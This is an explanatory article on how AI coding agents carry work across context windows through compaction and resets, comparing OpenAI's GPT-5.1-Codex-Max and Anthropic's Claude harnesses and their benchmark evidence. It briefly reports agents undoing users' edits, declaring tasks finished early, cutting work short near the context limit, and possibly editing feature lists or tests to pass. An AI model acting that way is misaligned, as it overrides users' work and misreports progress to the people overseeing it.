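# Training AI models to keep working across context resets and compaction

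## Context windows, compaction and three explanations of longer runs

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, can take into account only a limited amount of text at once. This limit is called its context window and is measured in tokens, the units in which models read and write text. A token is on average somewhat shorter than an English word. The limit rarely matters in a short chat, but it does for agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps using tools. They open files, run programs, search the web and act on the results. A program called the harness, or sometimes the scaffold, calls the model in a loop, runs the tools it requests and decides what text it sees at each step.

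Some tasks keep an agent working for hours and produce far more text than one context window can hold, so the harness, the software around the model, must carry the work from one window into the next. It usually does this by compaction, which replaces most of the history with a shorter version, generally a summary, and lets the same run continue. The harness used to handle this alone, but since late 2025 developers have also trained models for it. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is the best-known example. Over the same period, agents have become able to work longer without losing track of the task. It is hard to tell how much of that improvement comes from the training and how much from the software, because developers usually change both at once.

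### What fills the window

A model retains nothing from one call to the next, so at every step the harness sends the whole conversation again with the newest result at the end. According to *Context windows*, part of Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, the whole request counts toward the limit, including the standing instructions (the system prompt), tool definitions, earlier messages and tool results. The reply also counts, including the reasoning the model writes before it answers. Claude models have windows of 200,000 or one million tokens, depending on the model. The request fails if the input alone exceeds the window. When a newer model reaches the limit partway through a reply, the reply stops there.

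Most of the text in a coding agent's window is tool output. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* is an interactive simulation of a small job in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, with illustrative token counts. About 7,900 tokens of instructions and notes load before the user types anything, and the user's request, to fix a login bug, takes 45. The agent then reads four files, which cost 6,900 tokens, and runs a search (600) and the tests (1,200). Its own analysis and edits come to 1,800. At that rate about sixteen such fixes in a row would fill a window of 200,000 tokens. Measurements on real runs show the same imbalance: Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity Trap*, found that tool output made up around 84% of the tokens in an average turn of SWE-agent, an open-source coding harness. (A turn is one round of reasoning, action and result.)

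A larger window postpones the overflow, but the more tokens a window holds, the less accurately a model recalls a given item in it. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* calls this context rot. The decline is gradual and is smaller in some models than in others. Operators also pay for the history every time the harness resends it. For both reasons, harnesses often shorten the history well before the window is full.

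### Remedies that need no training

The mildest remedy is to delete old tool output. Once an agent has read a file and drawn conclusions from it, it seldom needs the raw text again, and it can reopen the file if it does. Anthropic's *Context editing* documents a version that, by default, starts clearing when the input passes 100,000 tokens. The software keeps the three most recent tool calls with their results and replaces each older result with a placeholder, so that the model can see that something is missing. The record of all tool calls and their parameters stays.

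Prompted compaction goes further by replacing the history with a summary. When the token count passes a threshold, the harness inserts an instruction to summarise, the model writes the summary, and the harness swaps it in for the history. "Prompted" here means that the model follows the instruction without having trained on the results. Anthropic's standard instruction asks for the task and its success criteria, the current state and the files involved, discoveries so far (including which approaches failed and why), the next steps, and anything else worth preserving, such as the user's preferences or promises made to the user. In Anthropic's worked example, a history of nearly 100,000 tokens shrinks to two or three thousand. Claude Code also gives the agent the five files it opened most recently, alongside the summary. Anthropic says the method is poorly suited to three kinds of work: tasks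 that require precise recall of early details, tasks that must keep an exact state across many variables, and work that relies heavily on tools running on Anthropic's servers, such as web search, where the software can miscount the tokens and compact too early.

In a context reset, the harness ends the session and starts a new one with an empty window, so the new session has only what earlier ones wrote down. The agent therefore keeps a progress file of what it has done and what remains. AI Engineer (2026), a conference for developers, presented a pattern in which an opening session turns a vague request, such as building a clone of the chat program Slack, into a list of features and other lasting files, and later sessions work from those. The agent can add to a file while the details are still in its context window, whereas it writes a summary all at once when the window is nearly full.

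As Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains, all these methods require the harness to make irreversible decisions about what to keep before anyone can tell which tokens later steps will need. A harness can reduce this problem by storing the complete log outside the context window, where the agent can look things up, but the agent must still realise that it should look.

### Deleting against summarising

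Summaries cost money to write and may drop details. In 2025, Lindenbauer and colleagues tested whether they work better than plain deletion. They ran SWE-agent on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues in open-source Python projects, with five model configurations and a limit of 250 turns. They tested each configuration under three conditions. In the baseline, the agent kept its full history. Under "observation masking", the harness replaced every tool result older than ten turns with a placeholder but kept the agent's reasoning and actions. Under summarisation, a model condensed 21 turns at a time and the harness kept the latest ten intact. The table gives the share of tasks solved and the average cost per task.

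| Model | Full history | Masking | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning on | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

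Both methods cut costs by roughly half in most rows, and summaries never beat masking by more than a point. Solve rates are within noise of the baseline except in the last row, where masking lost 4 points and summaries lost 9. Lindenbauer and colleagues conclude that masking, the simpler method, matches summaries. That seems right for their set-up, though the last row deserves more attention than it gets. The older history evidently helped there, and the summaries preserved less of it than the placeholders did.

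Summaries also lengthened runs in the study. Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning averaged 52 turns with summaries, 44 with masking and 50 with the full history. Qwen3-Coder's runs were 15% longer than the baseline. The researchers suspect that summaries hide signs of failure that would otherwise lead an agent to give up. The extra turns brought no clear gain in solved tasks, which is a reason to distrust claims about longer runs that come without task results.

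These results may not carry over to very long tasks. The first summary came only after 31 turns, so an average run went through one or two of them. Judging by the study's pilot runs, the history held perhaps 45,000 tokens at that point, while the models had windows of 122,000 to one million, so the harness was compacting to save money, not because it was short of room. Masking slows the growth of the history but doesn't stop it, since the reasoning and actions still accumulate. In the researchers' simulations, summaries overtook masking in longer runs. They also tried a hybrid that masks first and writes its first summary only after 53 turns, condensing 43 of them and keeping the latest ten. On 50 tasks with one model, it was 7% cheaper than masking and 11% cheaper than summaries, and its solve rate was 2.6 percentage points above the baseline, a difference of about one task.

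### What repeated compaction does to a fact

A run with one or two summaries cannot show what happens after a dozen, and a long task can require that many. In an invented example, an agent has a window of 200,000 tokens and its harness compacts at 180,000, or 90% of the window, which is also the default in Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software. Fixed instructions take up 10,000 tokens of every window and each summary takes 5,000, so the first window has room for 170,000 tokens of work and each later one has room for 165,000. If the task produces 2,000,000 tokens, the first twelve windows hold 170,000 + 11 × 165,000 = 1,985,000 of them, and the last 15,000 go into a thirteenth. The task therefore needs 12 compactions.

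A user might say at the start of the run that the agent must not change a certain folder. If each compaction independently keeps this instruction with probability 0.95, it survives all twelve with probability 0.95¹² ≈ 0.54. Halving the rate of loss, as training might do, would raise that to 0.975¹² ≈ 0.74. For a 90% chance of survival, each compaction would need to have a 99.1% chance of keeping the instruction.

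A larger window produces the same gain without better summaries. With a million-token window and compaction at 900,000 tokens, the same task needs only two compactions, and a fact with a 0.95 chance of surviving each one survives both about 90% of the time. The gain alone doesn't show whether the larger window or better summaries caused it.

The assumption of independence is crude, because an obviously important fact probably gets into every summary while a stray detail drops out early. If half the facts always survived and the other half survived each compaction with probability 0.9, the average per compaction would still be 0.95, but about 64% of facts would last through all twelve compactions instead of 54%. The calculation also leaves out other ways to recover a fact, such as reading a progress file or the code itself. Compaction does the most damage to facts that exist nowhere else,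 such as a restriction the user stated in conversation.

### Three explanations of longer runs

One of the explanations involves reinforcement learning. The developer has the model attempt a task many times. Each complete attempt, from the instruction to the final result, is called a rollout, and an automatic check, such as a set of software tests, gives it a numerical score called the reward. The training algorithm then makes the model's choices in high-scoring rollouts more probable and those in low-scoring rollouts less probable. Nobody has to label the helpful steps, because over many rollouts they appear more often in the successful ones. If the rollouts contain compactions and the algorithm treats the summaries like the model's other choices, the reward shapes the summaries too. This is one form of trained compaction, meaning that training has optimised the model's summaries or its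 work after them.

Suppose a developer's new agent works reliably for a day, while the old one became unreliable after an hour. There are three ordinary explanations for the difference.

- General capability. The new model makes fewer mistakes per step, reads long text better and writes better summaries, without having practised any of this specifically. It should then do better in almost any harness, and on short tasks as well.
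- Reinforcement learning on agent tasks. The model has practised long jobs with tools, and has become better at checking its work and recovering from errors. The gain should appear on agent tasks in any reasonable harness, and less on ordinary questions.
- A better harness. The developer improved the summary instruction, added a progress file or compacts at a better moment. An older model in the new harness should then improve too.

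None of these explanations neatly fits a model that has trained with a harness's own compaction procedure. The improvement comes from reinforcement learning, but the model has learned to use one part of one harness. It doesn't use the skill when there is no compaction, and the skill may transfer only in part to a harness that compacts differently, for example by using another summary format or not reopening recent files. A different model in the original harness would have the same procedure but no training with it. How much of the improvement is attributed to the model or the harness therefore depends on which combinations are compared.

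### Three tests

The simplest comparison is a model swap, which changes the model and keeps the harness. Anthropic's engineers did this incidentally when they moved a harness from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to the newer Claude Opus 4.5. They had built context resets into the harness because Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up early near its context limit. Opus 4.5 did not have this tendency, and Anthropic described the resets as now "dead weight". A swap like this shows that something in the model changed, but it cannot show whether the cause was general capability or reinforcement learning, since two models usually differ in both. It also favours whichever model the harness was tuned for.

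A component swap keeps the model and removes or replaces one part of the harness, as the masking study did. In another example, from the search benchmark *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), the same GPT-5 answered 55.9% of questions correctly with a keyword search tool and 70.1% with a stronger one. This kind of test can mislead because a replacement part may need its own adjustment. When Lindenbauer and colleagues moved their ten-turn masking setting to OpenHands, another coding harness, results fell sharply and recovered only with a setting of 58 turns. OpenHands keeps failed attempts in the history that SWE-agent leaves out, so ten turns there hold less useful material. If the model has trained with the part, removing it also takes away the conditions in which the model practised, so the drop in score reflects both the missing part and the unfamiliar conditions.

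The crossed comparison takes two versions of one model, one trained with compaction and one without, and runs each with and without compaction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the version trained without compaction solves 40% of some long tasks when the harness does not compact and 45% when it does, while the version trained with compaction solves 42% and 55%. Training then adds 2 points when the harness does not compact and 10 when it does. Of the total gain of 15 points, 2 come from training alone, 5 from the harness alone, and 8 appear only when both are present. Those 8 points don't fit any of the three explanations, because they can't be credited to training or the harness alone.

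This comparison is hard to run on a task longer than the window, because without compaction the attempt ends when the window is full. Experimenters can allow a larger window in the cells without compaction, but that also changes the peak length (the largest context the model may use at any moment). The bigger obstacle is that the crossed comparison requires the ability to train the model, whereas a model swap requires only the ability to call a model, and a component swap requires only control of the harness. The developers of the leading commercial models seldom publish a crossed comparison.

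### The benchmarks and their faults

Most of the evidence on longer runs comes from scores on a few public benchmarks. One of them, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 problems from 12 Python projects. The agent receives an issue and the code from before the fix, and hidden tests check whether its change works. OpenAI, which put the set together in 2024, stopped using it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set) had material faults, mostly tests that reject correct solutions. Every leading model that OpenAI probed could also reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks, which suggests that those tasks were in its training data. OpenAI recommended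 SWE-bench Pro instead, but later audited that benchmark too and estimated that about 30% of it is broken.

The research institute Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 problems and now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Its scores from before and after February 2026 are not strictly comparable, because it made large changes to its scaffold that month, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. The problems may also be too short to test compaction. At the rate of the masking study's pilot runs, a 50-turn attempt uses roughly 70,000 tokens, which fits easily into a 200,000-token window, so a high score is little evidence of how well a model handles compaction unless the harness compacts early on purpose.

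Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests agents on a command line. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), it has 89 tasks that people wrote and checked by hand, such as compiling software, training a model or repairing a broken system. Each task has an isolated environment and a set of tests, and the benchmark comes with a standard harness, Terminus 2. There are only 89 tasks, so one more success raises the score by 1.1 points. *TerminalWorld* (2026), which proposes a rival benchmark, objects that tasks in such benchmarks often differ from what developers do at a terminal, so a high score may not carry over to routine work.

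BrowseComp-Plus has 830 hard factual questions, which an agent must answer using a fixed collection of 100,195 documents. A language model grades the answers. Because the collection is fixed, changes to the web don't add noise to the scores. The question set started at 1,266, but questions were dropped if OpenAI's o3 and human annotators could not assemble the evidence for them, so the remaining set leans toward questions with traceable answers. Scores still depend heavily on the harness. In *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research* (2026), GPT-5.2 had a limit of 100 steps, and 354 of its 830 attempts reached the limit and were counted as wrong.

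## GPT-5.1-Codex-Max: OpenAI's first model trained for compaction

OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 19 November 2025 as the new default model for Codex, its coding agent. Codex is available as a command-line program (the Codex CLI), an editor extension and a cloud service. All three use the same harness, which could already compact conversations before this release. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) describes the model as the company's first "natively trained to operate across multiple context windows".

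When a session nears the limit of the context window, Codex compacts it and the model continues in a fresh window. This repeats until the task is done. OpenAI said the model could work coherently over millions of tokens in one task and had worked on tasks for more than 24 hours in internal evaluations. As a demonstration, the company showed a trimmed and sped-up video of the model reorganising the Codex CLI's code.

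The 24-hour figure is hard to interpret. OpenAI didn't say how many such runs there were, how many ended in a correct result, or how long the previous model lasted on the same tasks. Elapsed time also depends on how long the agent waits for tests and other programs to finish, so a day-long run might involve dozens of compactions or only a few.

### What "natively trained" leaves open

OpenAI has not published the training method. It may have included compactions in the model's reinforcement learning and used the reward to train both the summaries and the work, as the published method SUPO does. It may instead have trained only the work that follows a summary, or shown the model examples of good summaries without any reward. These methods would teach different skills. A model that has learned to write good summaries should help any model that continues from them, while a model that has learned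 only to continue from summaries should cope better with summaries from any source.

On the day of the release, the programmer Simon Willison noted in *Building more with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* that Hacker News readers were confused about the claim. Claude Code already summarised earlier turns automatically when its context ran out, and he asked whether the new model was simply better at doing that. OpenAI has published nothing that rules this out.

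OpenAI disclosed more about how it trained the model to preserve users' edits than about how it trained compaction. Its Codex models tended to undo edits that a user made while the models were working. The *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), the safety document for the release, explains that OpenAI added a simulated user who made conflicting edits during reinforcement learning, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone. On a test of avoiding destructive actions, GPT-5-Codex scored 0.66, GPT-5.1-Codex 0.70 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 0.75. Other things also changed between those models, so this training may not explain the whole improvement. OpenAI did not disclose what it rewarded for compaction or report a test aimed at it.

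### The launch scores

OpenAI compared the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.1-Codex, on three coding benchmarks. One of them, SWE-Lancer, consists of real freelance programming jobs, and a solution must pass tests that professional engineers wrote.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.1-Codex (high effort) | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (extra high effort) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 73.7% | 77.9% | 4.2 |
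| SWE-Lancer | 66.3% | 79.9% | 13.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 52.8% | 58.1% | 5.3 |

The two columns differ in reasoning effort as well as in training for compaction. Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how long the model thinks before it acts, and the extra high level was new with this release. Willison gives OpenAI's score for the new model on SWE-bench Verified at high effort as 76.5%. At equal effort the gain is therefore 2.8 points, or 14 of the 500 problems. The extra thinking accounts for the other 1.4 points, or 7 problems, which is a third of the headline gain. OpenAI gave no such breakdown for SWE-Lancer or Terminal-Bench.

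OpenAI also built GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on an update to its general reasoning model, which had been trained on agent tasks in software, mathematics and research. At medium reasoning effort, Codex-Max beat GPT-5.1-Codex on SWE-bench Verified while using 30% fewer thinking tokens. Compaction probably did not cause this improvement, because most attempts at these problems should fit within one context window. A better general model or more practice on coding tasks is a more likely explanation.

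OpenAI said it ran all its evaluations with compaction enabled, and it published no scores for the new model with compaction off. It also didn't report how often compaction occurred, which would have been easy and useful to include, since compaction can't have helped on a task that never triggered it. The largest gain was on SWE-Lancer, where some jobs may be long enough to fill a context window, but the published figures don't show whether they are. On Terminal-Bench the model ran inside the Codex CLI, so that score reflects both OpenAI's model and its harness.

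### The cybersecurity gains that OpenAI credits to compaction

OpenAI makes its most specific claims about the benefits of compaction in its security tests. An agent looking for a way into a system tries many paths, and the commands it runs print long logs that quickly fill its context window. OpenAI let the model use up to ten context windows in these tests, and named the model's better handling of long tasks as one of the main causes of its improved results.

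The first of the three kinds of test was capture-the-flag challenges, in which the agent must break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI attributes the gain on these to compaction, which lets the model keep making progress where it would otherwise fail when its context window filled. In the second, CVE-Bench, the agent must find and exploit real flaws in web applications. OpenAI ran 34 of the 40 challenges without giving the agent the source code, and again credited the improvement to work across several context windows.

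The third, Cyber Range, is a set of multi-step attacks on an emulated network, and the model gets 16 attempts at each scenario. On the four scenarios that have scores for earlier models, GPT-5 passed none, GPT-5.1 passed one, GPT-5-Codex passed two and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed all four. On four new scenarios, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed two, partly solved another through an unintended misconfiguration, and failed the hardest one.

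The explanation is plausible, but OpenAI doesn't say whether the earlier models also had ten windows. In the previous section's invented example, ten windows would have room for about 1.66 million tokens of work, nearly ten times as much as one. If the earlier models had to stop at the end of one window, much of the gain could come from the extra room, and an earlier model with an ordinary summarising instruction might have gained from it too. To show that the training helped, OpenAI would need to show that an earlier model did worse when compacting under the same conditions.

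Results on other long tasks were less striking. The model scored higher than any earlier OpenAI model on MLE-bench, in which an agent has 24 hours to build an entry for a machine-learning competition, and on PaperBench, in which it must reproduce published research from scratch. Both are among the tests OpenAI uses to assess whether a model could speed up AI research, and OpenAI describes the improvement across the group as modest.

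### What outside testers found

The security firm Irregular, one of three outside organisations that tested the model before release, gave it 41 attack challenges. The model solved 26 and GPT-5 solved 29. Both solved 17 of the 18 easy challenges, but GPT-5 solved 11 of the 17 medium ones to the newer model's 9. GPT-5 also solved one of the six hard ones, and the newer model solved none. Irregular had access to compaction software but little time to experiment with it, so its tests didn't make full use of the feature. *ChatGPT 5.1 Codex Max*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, contrasts this apparent decline with the large gains in OpenAI's three internal evaluations.

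Irregular's result is consistent with OpenAI's account, since internal gains produced by compaction should shrink in a harness that barely uses it. It's also consistent with OpenAI having worked harder at getting good results out of its own model. The two sets of tests used different challenges and software, and neither includes a reported result for GPT-5 in a harness that compacts.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, ran its evaluations, then enabled compaction and reran every task configuration in which at least one attempt had exceeded 100,000 tokens. Performance rose slightly overall, but the effect was inconsistent and performance fell in some settings. Because only compaction changed between the runs, this is better evidence about its effect than any of the launch scores. But OpenAI's examples for developers compact at 200,000 tokens, and if Apollo used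 a similar threshold, many of the selected runs would never have triggered compaction.

The most detailed outside evaluation came from METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI systems work on their own. Its main measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a 95% interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. OpenAI's 24-hour figure is not comparable because it measures how long the model kept running. METR also tested two versions of the model on two software projects that it expected to take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours each. The versions made a combined five attempts at each project, and all failed, as GPT-5's had, though one got notably further.

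METR measured its headline figure in its own main scaffold, which doesn't use OpenAI's style of compaction. It allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, its largest budget ever, though going beyond 5 million helped only a little. METR then tried the model in Codex and in a simple scaffold with automatic compaction, and it seemed to do worse in both. In Codex, its estimated time horizon was below one hour.

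That is a surprising result for a model whose training included tasks in the Codex CLI, and which OpenAI recommends only for Codex or similar environments. METR calls the comparison preliminary. It ran the extra scaffolds on a somewhat different set of tasks, and the one with automatic compaction was much less developed than the main one. METR also had little time. On 12 November, OpenAI told METR that a bug might have affected the model it was testing and that it should ideally repeat its runs, and METR shared a draft of its report two days later. In its system card, OpenAI states the finding more mildly, saying that METR did not see significantly better performance with compaction.

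METR suspects that Codex suits a different way of working, in which a person regularly checks in. Its February 2026 follow-up, *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex*, supports this. The follow-up compared GPT-5 in Codex with GPT-5 in Triframe, a METR scaffold in which several copies of the model propose and rate each action. Codex did better in only 14.5% of bootstrap samples (repeated random redraws of the results), though the difference was not statistically significant. At the end of many Codex runs, GPT-5 wrote a short report offering further help to a user who didn't exist. An agent that hands back its work early gets little benefit from compaction, however well it was trained for it. But the follow-up tested GPT-5, not a Codex model, so it is weak evidence about trained compaction. The researcher thought GPT-5-Codex might do better in Codex but doubted that it would more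 than double the time horizon.

METR has since revised its estimate of the model's time horizon slightly. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lists GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 173 minutes (81 to 411) on the original tasks. It gives no figure for the new, larger task suite, on which METR re-estimated only 14 of 33 models. GPT-5 was one of them, and its estimate rose from 138 minutes to 214. The 173 and 214 figures aren't comparable because they come from different task suites. On the original tasks, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon is about 25% longer than GPT-5's, and the intervals overlap almost entirely.

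### How OpenAI's compaction works from outside

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), by an OpenAI engineer, describes an early version of Codex that used ordinary prompted compaction and ran it only when the user typed a command. Codex now starts compaction itself when the token count passes a limit, and sends the conversation to a special service on OpenAI's servers.

Other developers can use the same compaction system through OpenAI's API, which lets outside programs call its models. OpenAI documents three ways to start compaction.

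| Method | What starts compaction | Tools and settings changed during the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | OpenAI's server, when the conversation passes a threshold that the developer sets | Carried over by the server |
| Explicit trigger | The developer, by adding a trigger to a request | The developer must supply them again |
| Separate request | The developer, by sending the whole conversation, which must still fit in the window | The developer must supply them again |

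With the automatic method, compaction can happen in the middle of a reply, and the model then continues. The server also guarantees that tools added during the conversation remain available after repeated compactions. None of this depends on how well the model summarises, so some of the stability of a long run comes from ordinary software rather than the model.

The new window contains a compaction item, which holds the important earlier state and reasoning, and may also contain some earlier messages. In an example from OpenAI's API reference, the user's request for a web page for a dog-petting café reappears in full beside the compaction item. One short example can't establish that the server routinely keeps the user's messages in full, but if it does, a restriction stated at the start of a task would survive a dozen compactions even if the model did nothing to preserve it.

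Outsiders can't read the compaction item because OpenAI encrypts it, and OpenAI describes it as "not intended to be human-interpretable". Bolin writes that it preserves the model's "latent understanding" of the conversation, which could suggest something other than text, but it may just be an encrypted text summary. *Context Compaction Showdown* (2026), a comparison of coding agents, reports that OpenAI's server decrypts the item on the next turn and places an introductory instruction before the summary. It cites reverse engineering by Simon Zhou, who found that the hidden instructions closely match those that the open-source Codex program uses with other models. On this account, OpenAI probably encrypts the item to support customers who don't let it store their data. This evidence is second-hand, and even if the instructions match, the model could still have been trained for compaction,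 since a model can train with any instruction.

The encryption makes the training claim harder to check because researchers can't list the facts a summary omitted or compare two models' summaries of the same history. They can only question the model afterwards, and a wrong answer could mean either that the summary left out the fact or that the model failed to use it.

Swapping models inside Codex doesn't solve this either. *Codex CLI Context Management Research*, a set of notes on the program's source code, quotes a check that sends conversations to OpenAI's compaction service only when OpenAI is the model's provider. Conversations with other providers' models go through a separate procedure. Replacing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with a competitor's model therefore also changes the compaction method, unless the experimenter makes both models use the same one.

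### OpenAI's models of 2026

Later OpenAI models use the same interface. The examples in OpenAI's compaction guide include GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra (released on 17 November 2026). The guide explains how to use compaction, but not whether or how OpenAI trained these models for it.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* makes claims about results and cost on long work. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on GDPval v2, an internal benchmark of long projects from fields such as consulting and finance, and uses 22% fewer output tokens. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, it gains 5.2 points at less than a third of the cost. A model that writes fewer tokens fills its context window more slowly and needs fewer compactions, so its score on a long task could rise without any improvement in compaction.

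Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* reports that, with GPT-6.2, the API also now discards the model's earlier reasoning when it detects that an outside harness has edited the conversation history. This seems to cover the observation masking that Lindenbauer and colleagues tested, which is meant to leave the agent's reasoning in place. If masking now makes GPT-6.2 lose that reasoning, OpenAI's own compaction would have an advantage over masking that is unrelated to the quality of its summaries.

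## Claude: progress files, context resets and what newer models stopped needing

Anthropic has said a good deal about the software that carries its Claude models from one context window to the next, but much less about training the models to work this way. Its engineers first handled long tasks with progress files and fresh sessions, then removed parts of that harness as newer models managed without them. Some of these removals probably reflect an ability that moved from the software into the model, but the comparisons behind them also changed things other than the model's training.

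### The harness of November 2025

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) reports that even Claude Opus 4.5 fell short of building a production-quality web app when engineers gave it only a short request, such as building a clone of the chat site claude.ai, and ran it in a loop on the Claude Agent SDK. The SDK is a general-purpose harness that already did compaction, which in theory let the agent work for as long as the task required.

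Anthropic saw the agent fail in two ways. Often it tried to build the whole app at once and ran out of context partway through. In the next session, it found a half-built, undocumented feature and spent much of its time guessing what had happened and getting the app to run again. Compaction didn't prevent this, because the summaries didn't always include clear instructions. Later in a project, the agent would start a new session, see that some features already worked, and declare the job done. This mistake is easy to make in a new session, because an agent that hasn't seen the full plan can't tell what is missing from a working app.

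The harness that Anthropic built in response gives the opening session its own prompt and a separate job, which is to set up the project for the sessions that follow. The company calls this session the initializer agent. It leaves behind:

- A feature list, which expands the user's request into specific behaviours. For the claude.ai clone it had over 200 entries, such as a user opening a new chat, typing a question and seeing a reply. Each entry has a description, steps for testing it and a field for whether it passes, and every entry starts out as failing.
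- A start-up script that launches the app, so that later sessions don't have to work out how.
- A progress file, in which the agents log what they have done.
- A first commit in git, the version-control system that records each saved change to a project and makes it possible to undo one.

Every later session gets a different instruction: make incremental progress, then leave the code in a state from which a developer could start a new feature without cleaning up first. Prabaker and Wilson (2026), of Anthropic's Applied AI team, break such a session into six steps in their talk *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*:

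1. Find the working directory and read the progress record.
2. Run the start-up script and a quick test, to confirm that the app works before changing it.
3. Choose exactly one feature whose tests don't pass.
4. Build it and try it out in a real browser.
5. If it works, save the change in git and set the feature's entry in the list to passing.
6. Repeat in a new session with an empty window until every feature is done.

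The feature list guards against both failures. An agent that must pick one entry can't attempt the whole app at once, and an agent that finds dozens of entries marked as failing has little reason to stop. This works only if the agent doesn't change the list to suit itself. Two measures discourage such changes but can't prevent them. The team stored the list as JSON, a rigid data format that its models were less likely to overwrite than ordinary formatted text. Anthropic's prompting guide of October 2025 also suggests telling the model that removing or editing tests is unacceptable.

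This design requires many resets. If the agent works on only one feature per session, the claude.ai clone takes more than 200 sessions, whereas the invented two-million-token task in the first section needed 12 compactions. But requirements in the feature list don't fade with repeated resets, as they can with repeated compactions, because every session reads the same file, though any requirement that nobody wrote down is lost at the first reset.

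### Context anxiety, and why a reset cured it

Anthropic originally ran this harness on Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the resets also addressed another problem. As the model approached what it took to be its context limit, it began wrapping up even if the task was unfinished. Anthropic calls this behaviour context anxiety, though the term doesn't imply that the model feels anything. It differs from declaring victory early, where a new session misjudges the state of the project, because here the agent may know what remains and still cut the work short.

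In a later article on harness design, which InfoQ (2026) covered in April, Anthropic reports that Sonnet 4.5 did this so strongly that compaction alone couldn't sustain good performance on long tasks. Anthropic says the behaviour can persist after compaction because only a reset gives the agent a clean slate.

This explanation is incomplete. The window is mostly empty right after a compaction, so a model that rushed only because it was short of space should stop. It may keep rushing because of the summary, though this is conjecture. A model that is already wrapping up may describe the work as nearly finished, and the next window then opens with that description. In Anthropic's harness, a reset replaces that description with a list of failing features. The article doesn't separate the effect of the clean context from the effect of the list.

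Resets also have drawbacks. The files must hold enough for the next agent to continue cleanly, and restarting adds delay, uses extra tokens and makes the harness more complex.

Cognition saw the same behaviour in its coding agent, Devin, but used a different remedy. *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) describes the model taking shortcuts or leaving tasks incomplete when it seemed to be near the end of its context window, even with plenty of room left. Instructions at the start of the conversation weren't enough to stop this, so Cognition had to repeat them at the end of the prompt.

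Cognition got better results by turning on Sonnet 4.5's optional one-million-token window, then in beta, while capping the agent's use at 200,000 tokens. The model then behaved normally. An agent that has used 150,000 tokens has 25% of a 200,000-token window left, but 85% of a one-million-token window.

Cognition kept the cap at 200,000 tokens and changed only the nominal size of the window. The model therefore had about as much text to read as before, and any loss of accuracy from a long history (context rot) should have been about the same. The rushing seems to have depended on the model's estimate of its remaining space, not on the difficulty of working with a long history. Cognition gave no scores for the trick, so it is unclear how completely it worked.

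Cognition also found that Sonnet 4.5 wrote notes to itself in files unprompted, especially near the end of its window. The company tried removing some of its own memory management and relying on these notes, but performance fell. The notes sometimes paraphrased the task and left out important details, and in some cases the agent used more tokens writing summaries than solving the problem. Cognition attributed this to reinforcement learning that hadn't yet progressed far enough. That was an outside company's inference from the model's behaviour, and the rebuilt Devin's overall gain of 12% on Cognition's own tests can't settle it, since both the model and the harness had changed.

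### What Anthropic says it trained

Anthropic's own claim about training concerns context awareness, a feature of Sonnet 4.5 and the smaller Haiku 4.5 that is narrower than summaries or resets. At the start of a conversation, Anthropic's API gives the model the size of its context window. After each tool call, it adds an update, for example that 35,000 of 200,000 tokens have been used and 165,000 remain.

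In October 2025, Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* described Claude as "natively trained to use this context [information about remaining space] precisely", so that it would persist "in the task until the very end" and not have to guess how many tokens remained. By June 2026, Anthropic had dropped "natively" and slightly reworded the rest of the claim. By October 2026, it had removed the sentence about training but still described the feature.

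That wording describes training to pace work within one window. It doesn't cover writing a good summary or resuming work from a progress file. OpenAI's phrase for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, by contrast, referred to operating across several windows.

Anthropic's engineers and Cognition also saw the opposite of the stated aim, with a model trained to persist until the very end stopping early. In its prompting guide from the same month, Anthropic warns that Claude may try to wrap up as it nears the limit, and recommends telling it when the harness compacts automatically. The sample text includes the instruction "do not stop tasks early due to token budget concerns".

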